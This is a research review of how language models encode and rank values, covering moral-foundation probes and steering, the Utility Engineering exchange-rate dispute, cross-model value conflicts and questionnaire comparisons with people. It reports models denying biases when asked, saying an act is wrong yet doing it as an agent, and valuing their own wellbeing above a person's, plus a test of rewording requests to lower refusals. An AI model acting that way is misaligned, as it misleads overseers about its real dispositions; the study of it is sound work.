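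The arrangement doesn't fit moral foundations theory's split between individualizing foundations, which include liberty in the six-part version, and binding ones. In the table, the average cosine within these two groups is only 0.005 higher than the average between them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tested the split formally, but the test was too weak to settle the matter. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. However, the predicted split never ranked above fourth of the ten at any layer of the 1B model, which makes a strong version of it unlikely.

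That study emphasises another pair, care and sanctity, which its clustering algorithm put in the same group at 10 of 16 layers. The study suggests that both concern protection, either of people from harm or of sacred things from degradation. However, the cosine similarity between the two is below average at all three layers for which the study gives full figures, so the algorithm may have grouped them only because neither is close to the other concepts.

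A model can depart from the theory and still match people. Yu and colleagues note that the two-group split is unstable across cultures, and that in some non-Western samples fairness doesn't group with care either. Models can also match people closely on individual cases. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the morality of 68 sentences about acts such as donating a kidney or selling fake cancer drugs. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.97. This is compatible with the weak results on Reddit, because the 68 cases were mostly clear and the models gave explicit ratings.

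Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence against the rival theory that morality comes down to harm. The cosines rule out a single moral direction in the OLMo models, but the loyalty and authority directions nearly coincide, which fits poorly with a theory of five distinct foundations. Models also don't seem to sort moral text mainly by foundation. When an algorithm grouped the hidden states of moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B without using the labels, the groups' agreement with the foundations was at most 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

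The OLMo work also examined dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. About 12% of a dilemma's direction, measured by squared length, lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. The dilemma's two foundations contributed about equally. The study interprets this as a representation of the conflict before any verdict. But much of the remaining 88% may reflect writing style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were bare statements.

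### Before and after post-training

The directions separated the Reddit posts in all seven base models, so pretraining is enough to produce them. In OLMo-2 1B, they formed early in training. The mean cosine similarity between the foundations' directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

The effect of post-training on how clearly the directions separated posts depended on the model family. Yu and colleagues found that separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, it fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama's directions also became more consistent. Posts about a foundation lay on the wrong side of the non-moral posts at a third of the layers in the base 8B model, but at only 4% of layers after post-training.

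### What steering changed

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect output by steering each model while it answered a moral foundations questionnaire on a five-point scale. The vector they added was at most 20% as long as a typical hidden state at the layer being steered. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength of steering. The researchers had searched every layer for the steepest reliable response, so the result shows only that steering works at one layer or more, and it may not work throughout the network.

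The effects varied widely in size. At full steering strength, the reported slopes imply a shift of about 0.5 points in the post-trained Mistral 7B and only 0.03 in its base version. Llama 3.1 8B also became easier to steer after post-training, while the Qwen models became two to four times harder to steer. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the effects.

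The team also steered the models along the difference between care and authority and gave them a Schwartz values questionnaire. Theory predicts more universalism and benevolence, and less tradition and conformity. Across 14 models and six outcomes, 76% of the changes were in the predicted direction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the outcomes were averages that included the others, and a change of 0.001 counted as a success. A question about political ideology moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

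### Does a readable direction matter?

A probe trained on pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted" could succeed by recognising loaded words. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a classifier given only the words in each sentence, with no language model, could reach 86% accuracy on the same sentence pairs.

The same paper therefore introduced 200 pairs whose moral difference depends on context. In one, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The pairs came in four types, which varied the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. A probe trained on three types classified the fourth with 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for a word-based classifier. OLMo-2 1B evidently combines words into a representation that carries over to new situations. But the test concerned a single direction from wrong to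 right, so it doesn't show whether the separate directions for loyalty or authority depend on their usual vocabulary.

It is harder to rule out that the directions track topics rather than moral judgments. Yu and colleagues examined what the directions consist of using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were plausibly moral, such as one for descriptions of extreme suffering, which was among the closest to the care direction. But the features closest to the authority direction in Llama 3.1 8B included one for job titles containing "assistant" and another for organisational management. Authority comes up in both subjects, but recognising them requires no moral judgment.

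Directions can also be similar because every probe contrasts its concept with the same neutral sentences. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* found a mean cosine of 0.53 between the directions for six non-moral concepts that shared 40 neutral statements. When six non-moral concepts, including tense and topic, each had their own matched neutral sentences, the mean was 0.01. The moral foundations also had matched sentences, so shared neutral text cannot explain their mean of 0.26.

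The direction a probe finds for a moral foundation such as "authority" depends heavily on the sentences used. As a check, the study computed new directions from 30 of the original human-validated vignettes. The new directions again had positive cosines with one another, but each foundation's new direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its old one. By the same method, the old directions for different foundations had a mean cosine of 0.41 with one another.

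The most serious worry is that the directions reflect general negativity. Yu and colleagues scored their scenarios with a sentiment word list and found no shared lean toward negative words. But a word list cannot detect unkindness described in neutral words, such as cancelling a blind date on first seeing the other person. The OLMo study included sentiment among its non-moral concepts but did not test emotionally charged, non-moral sentences against matched neutral ones, so what its six directions have in common could be moral or merely emotional.

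Later evidence suggests that much of the effect is general. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared moral judgments with other normative judgments and with plain descriptions in 14 models, and isolated a direction for whether a moral standard was at issue. Adding this direction made moral words 6 to 39 percentage points more likely when the prompt asked which standard applied. When the prompt asked for a judgment, adding it made the models evaluate all three kinds of statement more negatively, and the shift was not consistently larger for moral statements. Interventions on the moral category weakened specifically moral judgment by only a few per cent.

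Cho and colleagues found a related overlap among moral, grammatical and economic value in Qwen2.5 7B. The model rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning children as ungrammatical, and its price estimates for objects followed the morality of the surrounding story more closely than they followed the real prices. Reversing the moral direction in the model's hidden states raised the correlation between estimated and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of animal size and other properties unrelated to value did not change, so the direction in this model is specific to value in general rather than to morality.

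The same study found that removing the moral direction had no reliable effect, but reversing it lowered the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. That is still considerable agreement, so a direction can influence an answer without being its only source. Similarly, in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the original language.

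*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma that showed whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised. The direction also showed this on new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk, a failure that high probe accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Steering experiments also need a control, since any large enough push may disturb a model. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compares steering along its direction from unpleasant to pleasant states with steering along random directions of the same length. Neither moral foundations study reports such a comparison for its steering. In the OLMo study, adding a foundation's direction increased continuations that matched the foundation more than it increased others, and removing the direction harmed the matching continuations more. However, the largest effects required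 pushes far outside the model's normal range, and the study calls these results preliminary.

### Knowing what counts as wrong

Even a perfectly controlled moral direction might not determine how a model behaves. A model needs to represent what people consider wrong whether it is continuing a sermon or a tyrant's monologue. A con artist also knows what other people consider dishonest. A model is disposed to avoid wrongdoing only if representing an act as wrong makes the model less likely to do it.

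*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) takes scenarios in which someone could report another person's misconduct and asks a model "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" The first answer expresses a norm, the second predicts human behaviour, and the third states what the model would do. The paper measures any mismatch among the three answers.

A model may not act as it says it would. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model, as an observer, whether an act is right, then puts it in a matching scenario as the agent and records what it does. A model can call an act wrong as an observer and still carry it out as the agent. Psychologists have long studied the same gap between judgment and action in people.

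Yu and colleagues measured how steering changes questionnaire answers, which is evidence about what a model endorses when asked. Testing for a disposition would mean strengthening or weakening a moral direction while the model acts as an agent, then comparing the effect with those of random directions and general negativity. Probes trained to predict a model's own preferences, instead of human moral labels, come closer to testing for a disposition, but using them first requires evidence that the model's choices are consistent enough to count as preferences.

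## What forced choices reveal about a model's rankings and trade-offs

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models, 18 open-weight and five proprietary, to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then tested whether the choices were consistent enough to predict from a single score for each outcome. For the most capable models they usually were, and the researchers concluded that AI systems were acquiring values of their own. The most disputed evidence concerned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which seemed to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The choices are orderly, but researchers disagree about what they measure.

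### From paired questions to scores

The 500 outcomes range from receiving $10 or a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question presents two outcomes as observations about the world, and the team asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order. If a model picked the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, its observed preference for the kayak over the other outcome would be 80%.

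With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the team asked about only 8,965 of them, about 7%. The software started with random pairs and fitted provisional scores. It then concentrated on outcomes it had seldom compared and on pairs with similar scores, because a pair with an obvious answer, such as $10 or an asteroid impact, adds little information.

The scores come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility, meaning how much the respondent values it, varies a little from one answer to the next. For outcome x, the utility follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². The respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

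P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose two outcomes have means of 0.9 and 0.3 and variances of 0.5 each. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root of 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, so the model prefers the first outcome with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. With variances of 2 each, the square root would be 2 and the probability Φ(0.3), or 62%. A weak preference can therefore come from similar means or from answers that vary a lot.

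An algorithm adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so a mean of 0.9 has no significance on its own. To test the fit, the team checked how often the language model chose the option with the higher mean in random pairs that the algorithm had not used.

### How well one ranking fits

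The paper compares GPT-4o with a simulated respondent that answers "A" or "B" at random:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Sampled triples that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The random respondent's share is above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. The percentages in the last row are converted from the paper's logarithms. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples violated transitivity by forming a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. The accuracy of a model's fitted utilities also correlated at 0.76 with its general capability, as measured by the knowledge test MMLU.

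Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with separate sets of outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and topic.

Choices this orderly cannot be noise, but they could come from a coarse ranking. Suppose a respondent sorts the 500 outcomes into ten tiers of 50, always prefers the higher tier, and flips a coin within a tier. Only about one random pair in ten falls within a single tier, so fitted scores would still predict about 95% of the choices, and cycles would appear in about 0.2% of triples. Both results are better than GPT-4o's, even though this respondent has no stable preferences within a tier. Such a coarse ranking is less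 likely in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested narrower topics, and accuracy was still 93% for outcomes about countries alone.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models' hidden states encode these scores. They trained linear probes on the hidden states to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's score, then used the results to predict the model's choices. These predictions were little better than chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but for Llama 3.3 70B they were nearly as accurate as those from scores fitted directly to choices. Larger models therefore represent something close to a ranking, but as with the moral directions, this representation may not affect their choices.

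In a further test, the team replaced the two-option format with open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and compared each reply with the scores for all the relevant options. The largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time, so the scores predict more than replies of "A" or "B". But these questions are also hypothetical, and a model may behave differently when its answer has consequences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and the models' behaviour.

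Other experiments examined risk and delay. In decision theory, the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between the utilities of the two results. Larger models came closer to this rule. Models also chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve much better than an exponential one. An exponential curve reduces a sum's value by the same percentage for each month of delay, while in a hyperbolic curve each extra month matters less as the delay grows. People also tend to discount hyperbolically. The team left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the result on delay applies only to the models that remained.

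### How a ranking becomes an exchange rate

A ranking does not show how many units of one good a model would give up for another. To estimate this, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that state a quantity, such as the number of people saved in a given country. For each good X, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The logarithm means that every doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The slope a measures how much the model responds to quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. The exchange rate is the ratio of quantities at which two goods have equal utility. If both have the same slope,

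N₂/N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂)/a)

With a slope of 0.5 and a difference in b of 0.9, the rate is e^1.8, so about six units of the second good equal one of the first. Because the formula is exponential, modest differences in utility produce large ratios.

The rate calculation also divides the difference in b by the slope. If a model hardly responds to numbers, with a slope of only 0.1, a difference in b of 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one. Yet with variances of 0.5 each, the model would choose one life from the favoured group over one from the other group only 59% of the time. A rate of ten can therefore reflect either a strong bias between groups or a weak bias combined with little sensitivity to how many people are saved. The team discarded goods whose curves fitted poorly, but a nearly flat curve can fit well and pass this check.

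*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) encounters the same difficulty in an experiment where models trade tokens for environmental benefits. A rate of two means the model is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one environmental unit. If the model gives tokens no weight, the rate is infinite. The paper summarises its estimates with medians because exchange rates are unbounded and skewed. The first version of *Utility Engineering* included a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹ in its chart of named individuals' wellbeing, which is hard to interpret as a trade any respondent would make.

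### The dispute over lives

GPT-4o's choices implied that it placed the highest value on lives in Nigeria, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China and Japan. Italy, France, Germany and the United Kingdom came next, and the United States was last. By the same method, about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues call these biases morally concerning and note that the model may deny them when asked directly.

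An independent researcher reran the experiments on lives with the team's released code. In the original wording, one option might state that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and the other that 500 Muslims are. Neither option mentions what happens to the other group. The researcher added this information, so that each option also stated who would die, and the rates changed:

| GPT-4o's implied rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
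|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

All four rates moved towards 1, but the order of the groups stayed the same. The exponential formula exaggerates such changes, but the underlying difference also shrank. With equal slopes, the drop from 6.2 to 1.7 means that the difference in b, relative to the slope, fell by about 70%.

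The researcher suspected that models interpret the original question as asking which piece of news they would rather hear. Hearing that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is only good news. Hearing the same about someone in the United States also means learning that they caught malaria, which is rare there and could point to an outbreak. A person who valued all lives equally might therefore prefer the news from Nigeria.

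Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the questions were meant to work roughly this way. They ask about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline and do not present the two outcomes as mutually exclusive. An option that also mentions deaths describes a different state, so its utility could well differ. Mazeika added that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so news of it should not carry the extra information that news of malaria does. In the same exchange, he argued that the original question already made it fairly clear that only one group would be saved. If GPT-4o had understood it that way, stating the deaths should have made little difference.

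The baseline matters beyond this experiment. The published version of *Utility Engineering* lists it as a limitation because each model can assume a different one. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on news of a cure. The team found little distortion from this in practice. Still, if the questions measure how much a model values news, the exchange rates do not support the paper's description of GPT-4o as willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life.

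The two sides came closer to agreement about position effects. When GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it picks "A", whichever option is listed first. It consistently picks the money if the amount is raised to $10,000 and the car if the amount is lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Combining the answers from both orders, which treats this habit as indifference, made the fitted scores more accurate across many models. The critic found the explanation sensible.

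Pooling both orders removes only the effect of position. A model might consider two options equal and break the tie by some faint association with the words. If it broke the tie the same way in all 20 answers, the method would record a preference of 100%. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries disappeared when the model could answer that it was indifferent, and returned when the model had to choose. This fits the idea that the rates measure how the model breaks ties. However, a model trained to avoid offence might choose the neutral option even if it has a bias that affects its other decisions.

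Mazeika reported that exchange rates also move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering, and compared quick and reasoned answers to fast and slow thinking in people. Reasoning may correct a careless association, or it may prompt the model to treat lives equally because it is supposed to. Mazeika accepted that models do not have a single utility function, but argued that their utilities remain meaningful even if they depend on how much a model reasons.

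A later informal test of newer models suggests that how a model ranks groups of people depends heavily on the words used to describe them. Among several immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 placed the highest value on the lives of "undocumented immigrants" and the second lowest on the lives of "illegal aliens". The two terms refer to largely the same people, so a rate computed from either one cannot be the value that the model gives to their lives.

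The order of the groups holds up better than the size of the rates, and it stayed the same for the groups in the replication when the wording changed. In the team's own checks, GPT-4o's scores also correlated strongly across changes to the language, spelling, option labels or phrasing of the question. Those checks didn't include the change that moved the rates most, which was explicitly stating what would happen to the people in the other option. Later replications examine whether the order carries over to other tasks, such as writing a news article.

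### Do different models share a ranking?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar scores, even when they come from different developers, and called this pattern utility convergence. They measured similarity by treating each model's scores as a list of numbers and computing the cosine between every pair of lists. In a separate experiment with 150 US policy proposals, most models also clustered closely together, while simulated politicians were spread from left to right.

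The team suspects that overlapping pretraining data causes the convergence, but did not test this. Doing so would require changing the pretraining text. The models it studied had also been post-trained as chat assistants, and developers often train assistants towards similar goals. The experiment cannot separate the effect of shared pretraining data from that of similar post-training.

Part of the convergence may also come from better measurement. Small models answer less consistently, so their fitted scores contain more noise. Two small models with identical preferences would have dissimilar scores if most of their answers were close to random. As models become more consistent, the noise shrinks and their scores become more similar, even if their preferences were just as similar before. To separate real convergence from reduced noise, researchers would need to estimate how reliable each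 model's scores are and correct for it.

The differences show more clearly in a much larger dataset. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The assistant has to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice.

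Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Claude models tended to stress ethical responsibility, Gemini to stress emotional depth, and Grok and OpenAI's models to stress efficiency. For other values, including social equity, the differences were less clearly tied to the developer.

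These results are compatible with utility convergence because the two studies used very different items. *Utility Engineering* used 500 outcomes, many of which almost any respondent would rank the same way, for example by placing the discovery of a new species in the Amazon above an asteroid impact. Zhang and colleagues looked for hard cases by rewriting requests to favour one value or the other, and they kept the scenarios with the most disagreement for closer study. To compare developers, they also asked Claude 4 Opus which values each model expressed *distinctively*, a method that leaves out whatever all twelve models have in common.

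The difference in items also affects rankings that others have fitted to the data. Tim, a researcher writing on an online forum about AI alignment, used the 43,960 questions with high disagreement to rank 3,302 values for each model. The method was a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value i a strength θi:

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

This works much like the Thurstonian formula, but with a slightly different curve and no separate variance for each item. An extra term accounted for questions worded to favour one value. The resulting rankings differed sharply between developers, and Claude's and Grok's were negatively correlated.

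That correlation is hard to interpret because the questions were selected for disagreement. Suppose two people agree on 90 of 100 questions. A researcher who keeps only the other ten will conclude that they are opposites, and one who adds 900 questions that both answer the same way will conclude that they are nearly identical. Similarly, the choice of items could make the same set of models appear to converge or diverge. To estimate how much the models share, researchers would need to sample items from a defined population, such as the requests that users make.

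The rankings also predicted some models' choices far better than others'. On held-out questions, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy was 88.1% for Grok 4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's 92.0% accuracy in *Utility Engineering* therefore doesn't extend to a ranking of abstract values expressed in chat answers. Sparse data, with about 27 contests per value, can't be the only reason for the low scores, since Grok 4 had the same questions.

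Tim also checked the rankings in longer conversations run by an automated auditor, using 20 pairs of values with large predicted differences. Most of the four models tested usually favored the value with the higher strength. The size of the difference mattered. Grok 4 scored 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", a gap of 7.10, which implies that it should almost always favor the first. GPT-4.1 mini had a gap of only 1.73 for the same pair, and its rankings predicted its behavior in the conversations less well. In another test, rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values generally did not make the model less likely to refuse.

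### Why values can look intransitive

A Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, so it cannot show that they are. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested for transitivity in *The Staircase of Ethics* and reported that models' moral preferences are non-transitive. They used GPT-4o to generate 3,302 dilemmas that each escalate over five steps. For example, someone who needs money finds a wallet, then a stranger claims it, then the stranger pulls a knife. At each step, the model being tested sees its earlier choices and chooses between two actions. Three language models had labelled each action with the moral foundation it served, such as care or loyalty, and people chose the label when all three disagreed.

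The evidence for non-transitivity comes from how often one foundation won against another:

| Comparison | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care over sanctity | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| Sanctity over fairness | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| Care over fairness | 52% | 53% | 54% |

In all three models, care beats sanctity, sanctity beats fairness, and care narrowly beats fairness. This order is consistent. It would be a cycle only if fairness beat care.

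DeepSeek-V3 favored care over fairness only 52% of the time, which is a surprisingly narrow margin. If care is some way above sanctity, and sanctity some way above fairness, care should beat fairness comfortably. The Thurstonian formula predicts 66% with equal variances and at least 57% whatever the variances, so the observed result doesn't fit a model with one fixed bell curve per foundation.

Sanctity's 57% against fairness may not need much explanation, however, because it could be a tie. Sanctity was one of the two foundations in only 1,115 of the 16,510 steps. If those steps were divided evenly among its five possible opponents, each comparison would have about 220 steps and a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points.

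Other shifts were larger. Llama 3 70B chose authority over liberty 62% of the time at the first step but only 33% at the last. The broad order was steadier, with care first for most models, followed by fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty and loyalty. Fairness ranks above sanctity in this list, even though sanctity beats it in direct comparisons, because the list counts wins across all comparisons. A foundation's rank therefore depends partly on which others it is compared with.

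Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack stable moral principles and imitate patterns that depend on context. But even a genuine cycle among foundations would not establish this, because a foundation is a label for many different actions. Suppose that a model gives nine actions the following invented utilities and always chooses the higher one:

| Foundation | Utilities of three actions |
|---|---|
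| Care | 2, 4, 9 |
| Sanctity | 1, 6, 8 |
| Fairness | 3, 5, 7 |

The model's choices between individual actions are transitive, but a cycle appears when a researcher groups the actions by moral foundation and counts the wins. If the model compares every action with every action from the other foundations, it chooses care over sanctity in five of the nine pairings, sanctity over fairness in five of nine, and fairness over care in five of nine.

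*Utility Engineering* and *The Staircase of Ethics* can therefore both be right about their data. *Utility Engineering* ranks specific outcomes, which mean roughly the same thing in every comparison, while *The Staircase of Ethics* ranks categories whose contents change from one dilemma to the next and change further as a dilemma escalates. For example, protecting someone from an insult and protecting someone from a knife both count as care, but a consistent model could rank loyalty to a friend above the first and below the second. Testing whether a model's priorities really shift as a dilemma escalates would require offering the same two actions at every step and changing only what came before.

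## How models' value profiles compare with human ones

A model's choices can fit a single ranking of values that doesn't resemble any person's. Researchers compare models with people by giving models the questionnaires that psychologists use, or by scoring the text models write for the same values. Across societies, people tend to rate care for those close to them as more important than dominance over others, and models often do the same without special prompting. People who rate one value highly also tend to rate its neighbours on Schwartz's circle highly and the opposite values low. Models show this pattern mainly when a prompt gives them a kind of person to imitate.

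### How a model fills in a questionnaire

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) used a standard questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who finds it important to look after those close to them. The respondent rates each description from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three descriptions measure each of the 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's theory, which subdivides his original ten. The model received all 57 in one prompt, with an instruction to answer only in numbers.

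A value's score is the average of its three ratings minus the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire. Someone who gives benevolence a 6 and power a 4, with an overall average of 5, gets the same scores as someone who gives them a 4 and a 2 with an average of 3. Psychologists make this correction for people too, because some respondents rate everything highly.

Testing for the circle requires many respondents, so researchers treat each session with the model as one respondent. They compute the correlation between each pair of values across sessions, then use multidimensional scaling to place the values on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together. With human data, the values form a rough circle. Procrustes analysis then shifts and rotates the model's map to match the human one as closely as possible, and the remaining distance between the two maps measures the misfit.

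Researchers can map the correlations between a model's values only if its answers vary between sessions. If it always rates benevolence at 6 and power at 1, there are no correlations to measure. To get this variation, Rozen and colleagues tried five prompts on six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, with 300 sessions for each prompt. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Three others told the model to answer as a person with a certain name, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character it had invented. The last, the "value anchor", told it to answer as a person with one priority, such as obeying all rules and laws.

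The team compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The sessions did not resemble a human population with the basic prompt, but with value anchors, the ranking of the values and the correlations between them came close to the human data, and the map resembled Schwartz's circle.

The anchors do not specify the circle directly, so the model has to infer that someone who prizes rules probably also respects tradition and has little taste for novelty. If telling a model to prize rules raised only its rating for rules, every pair of values would have the same slightly negative correlation, and the map would have no order. Rozen and colleagues therefore found good evidence that models know how human values go together. This is weak evidence of the model's own priorities, since an actor can use the same knowledge to play both a monk and a gambler convincingly.

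*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), a follow-up, tested seven open models on Schwartz's ten original values. The models scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to the human map, where 1 is a perfect match and two random arrangements of ten points would average below 0.2. Larger models did not consistently score higher. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights averaged 0.77, while Llama 3 8B averaged 0.81.

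About 53% of people have no single dominant value, so in one mixture the researchers gave that share of the weight to sessions with no value prompt, which raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.83. The prompted models also reproduced much of the human relation between values and behaviour, such as which causes people say they would donate to. The behaviour data also came from questionnaires, so they do not show what a model prompted in this way would do.

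### A worked case: five factors and ten values

Another problem with questionnaires is that models may have seen them in training. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, measured values in free text instead. They used language models to extract 123 values from a large collection of model-written answers. For each value, they then wrote a request for advice, such as one describing a situation in which helping others would require a large sacrifice from the user.

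Their 693 "subjects" were 33 models, each with 21 different prompts. Another language model scored how far each subject's answers supported or opposed each of the 123 values. A statistical method that groups values which rise and fall together reduced these to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The team also scored the subjects on Schwartz's ten values and published the correlations. Three of the factors show where the circle fits and where it doesn't. The rows follow the order of the circle, so the last row is next to the first:

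| Schwartz value | Risk-taking | Social responsibility | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.60 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Stimulation | +0.58 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism | +0.49 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Achievement | +0.24 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Power | +0.16 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Security | −0.78 | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| Conformity | −0.72 | −0.12 | +0.17 |
| Tradition | −0.57 | +0.19 | −0.11 |
| Benevolence | +0.09 | +0.65 | +0.12 |
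| Universalism | +0.18 | +0.41 | +0.47 |

Risk-taking mostly behaves as the circle predicts. Its correlation is highest with self-direction and falls steadily from there to power. It is strongly negative with security, conformity and tradition, then returns to about zero with benevolence. But the drop between power and security is abrupt for values that are neighbours on the circle. Social responsibility also has its highest and lowest correlations on opposite sides of the circle, with benevolence the highest and power the lowest.

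Rationality does not fit Schwartz's circle. It correlates at 0.47 with universalism but at only 0.12 and 0.08 with the values on either side, whereas the correlations should decline gradually around the circle. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a difference between models and humans, but they did not score any people in the same way. Rationality might fit the circle just as poorly in people, since the factor consists of objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic and neutrality, none of which is on Schwartz's list.

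Risk-taking's good fit also comes partly from how the factor was built. The 123 values used to form the factors included three of Schwartz's own: stimulation, conformity and tradition. Stimulation raises the risk-taking score, while conformity, tradition, safety and stability lower it, so correlating the score with Schwartz's values partly compares a value with itself. Also, 20 of the 21 prompts told the model to desire something specific, such as personal safety or new experiences, and most came from Schwartz's theory. As with the value anchors, the correlations largely describe how models carry out such instructions.

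The team also tested how well each set of values accounts for the correlations among the 123. On one common index, where researchers usually want at least 0.9, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On another index, the five factors did slightly worse than either version of Schwartz's theory. The new system has some advantage, but neither it nor Schwartz's theory describes the models well.

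A side experiment by Ye and colleagues helps test whether word co-occurrence could produce the circle. They took lists of words that models had given when asked about their values, matched each word to one of Schwartz's ten values, and counted which values appeared in the same lists. These co-occurrences mostly contradicted the circle.

### People and models sort the same statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same forced ranking task, a Q-sort. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. The columns had fixed sizes, with eight places at each end and 28 in the middle, so nobody could rate everything as important. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and software divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes. Each model did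 this ten times at each of two sampling settings.

The people's sorts fell into three shared viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. They used these viewpoints to map the statements, then built a map for each model and compared it with the human one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best score was 0.372, for GPT-5.1. On a second measure, which compares the distances between statements, the best score was only 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3.

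More consistent models were not more humanlike. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts correlated with each other at 0.997 at the lower setting, but its map scored just 0.065 against the human map. GPT-5.1's repeated sorts correlated at only 0.473.

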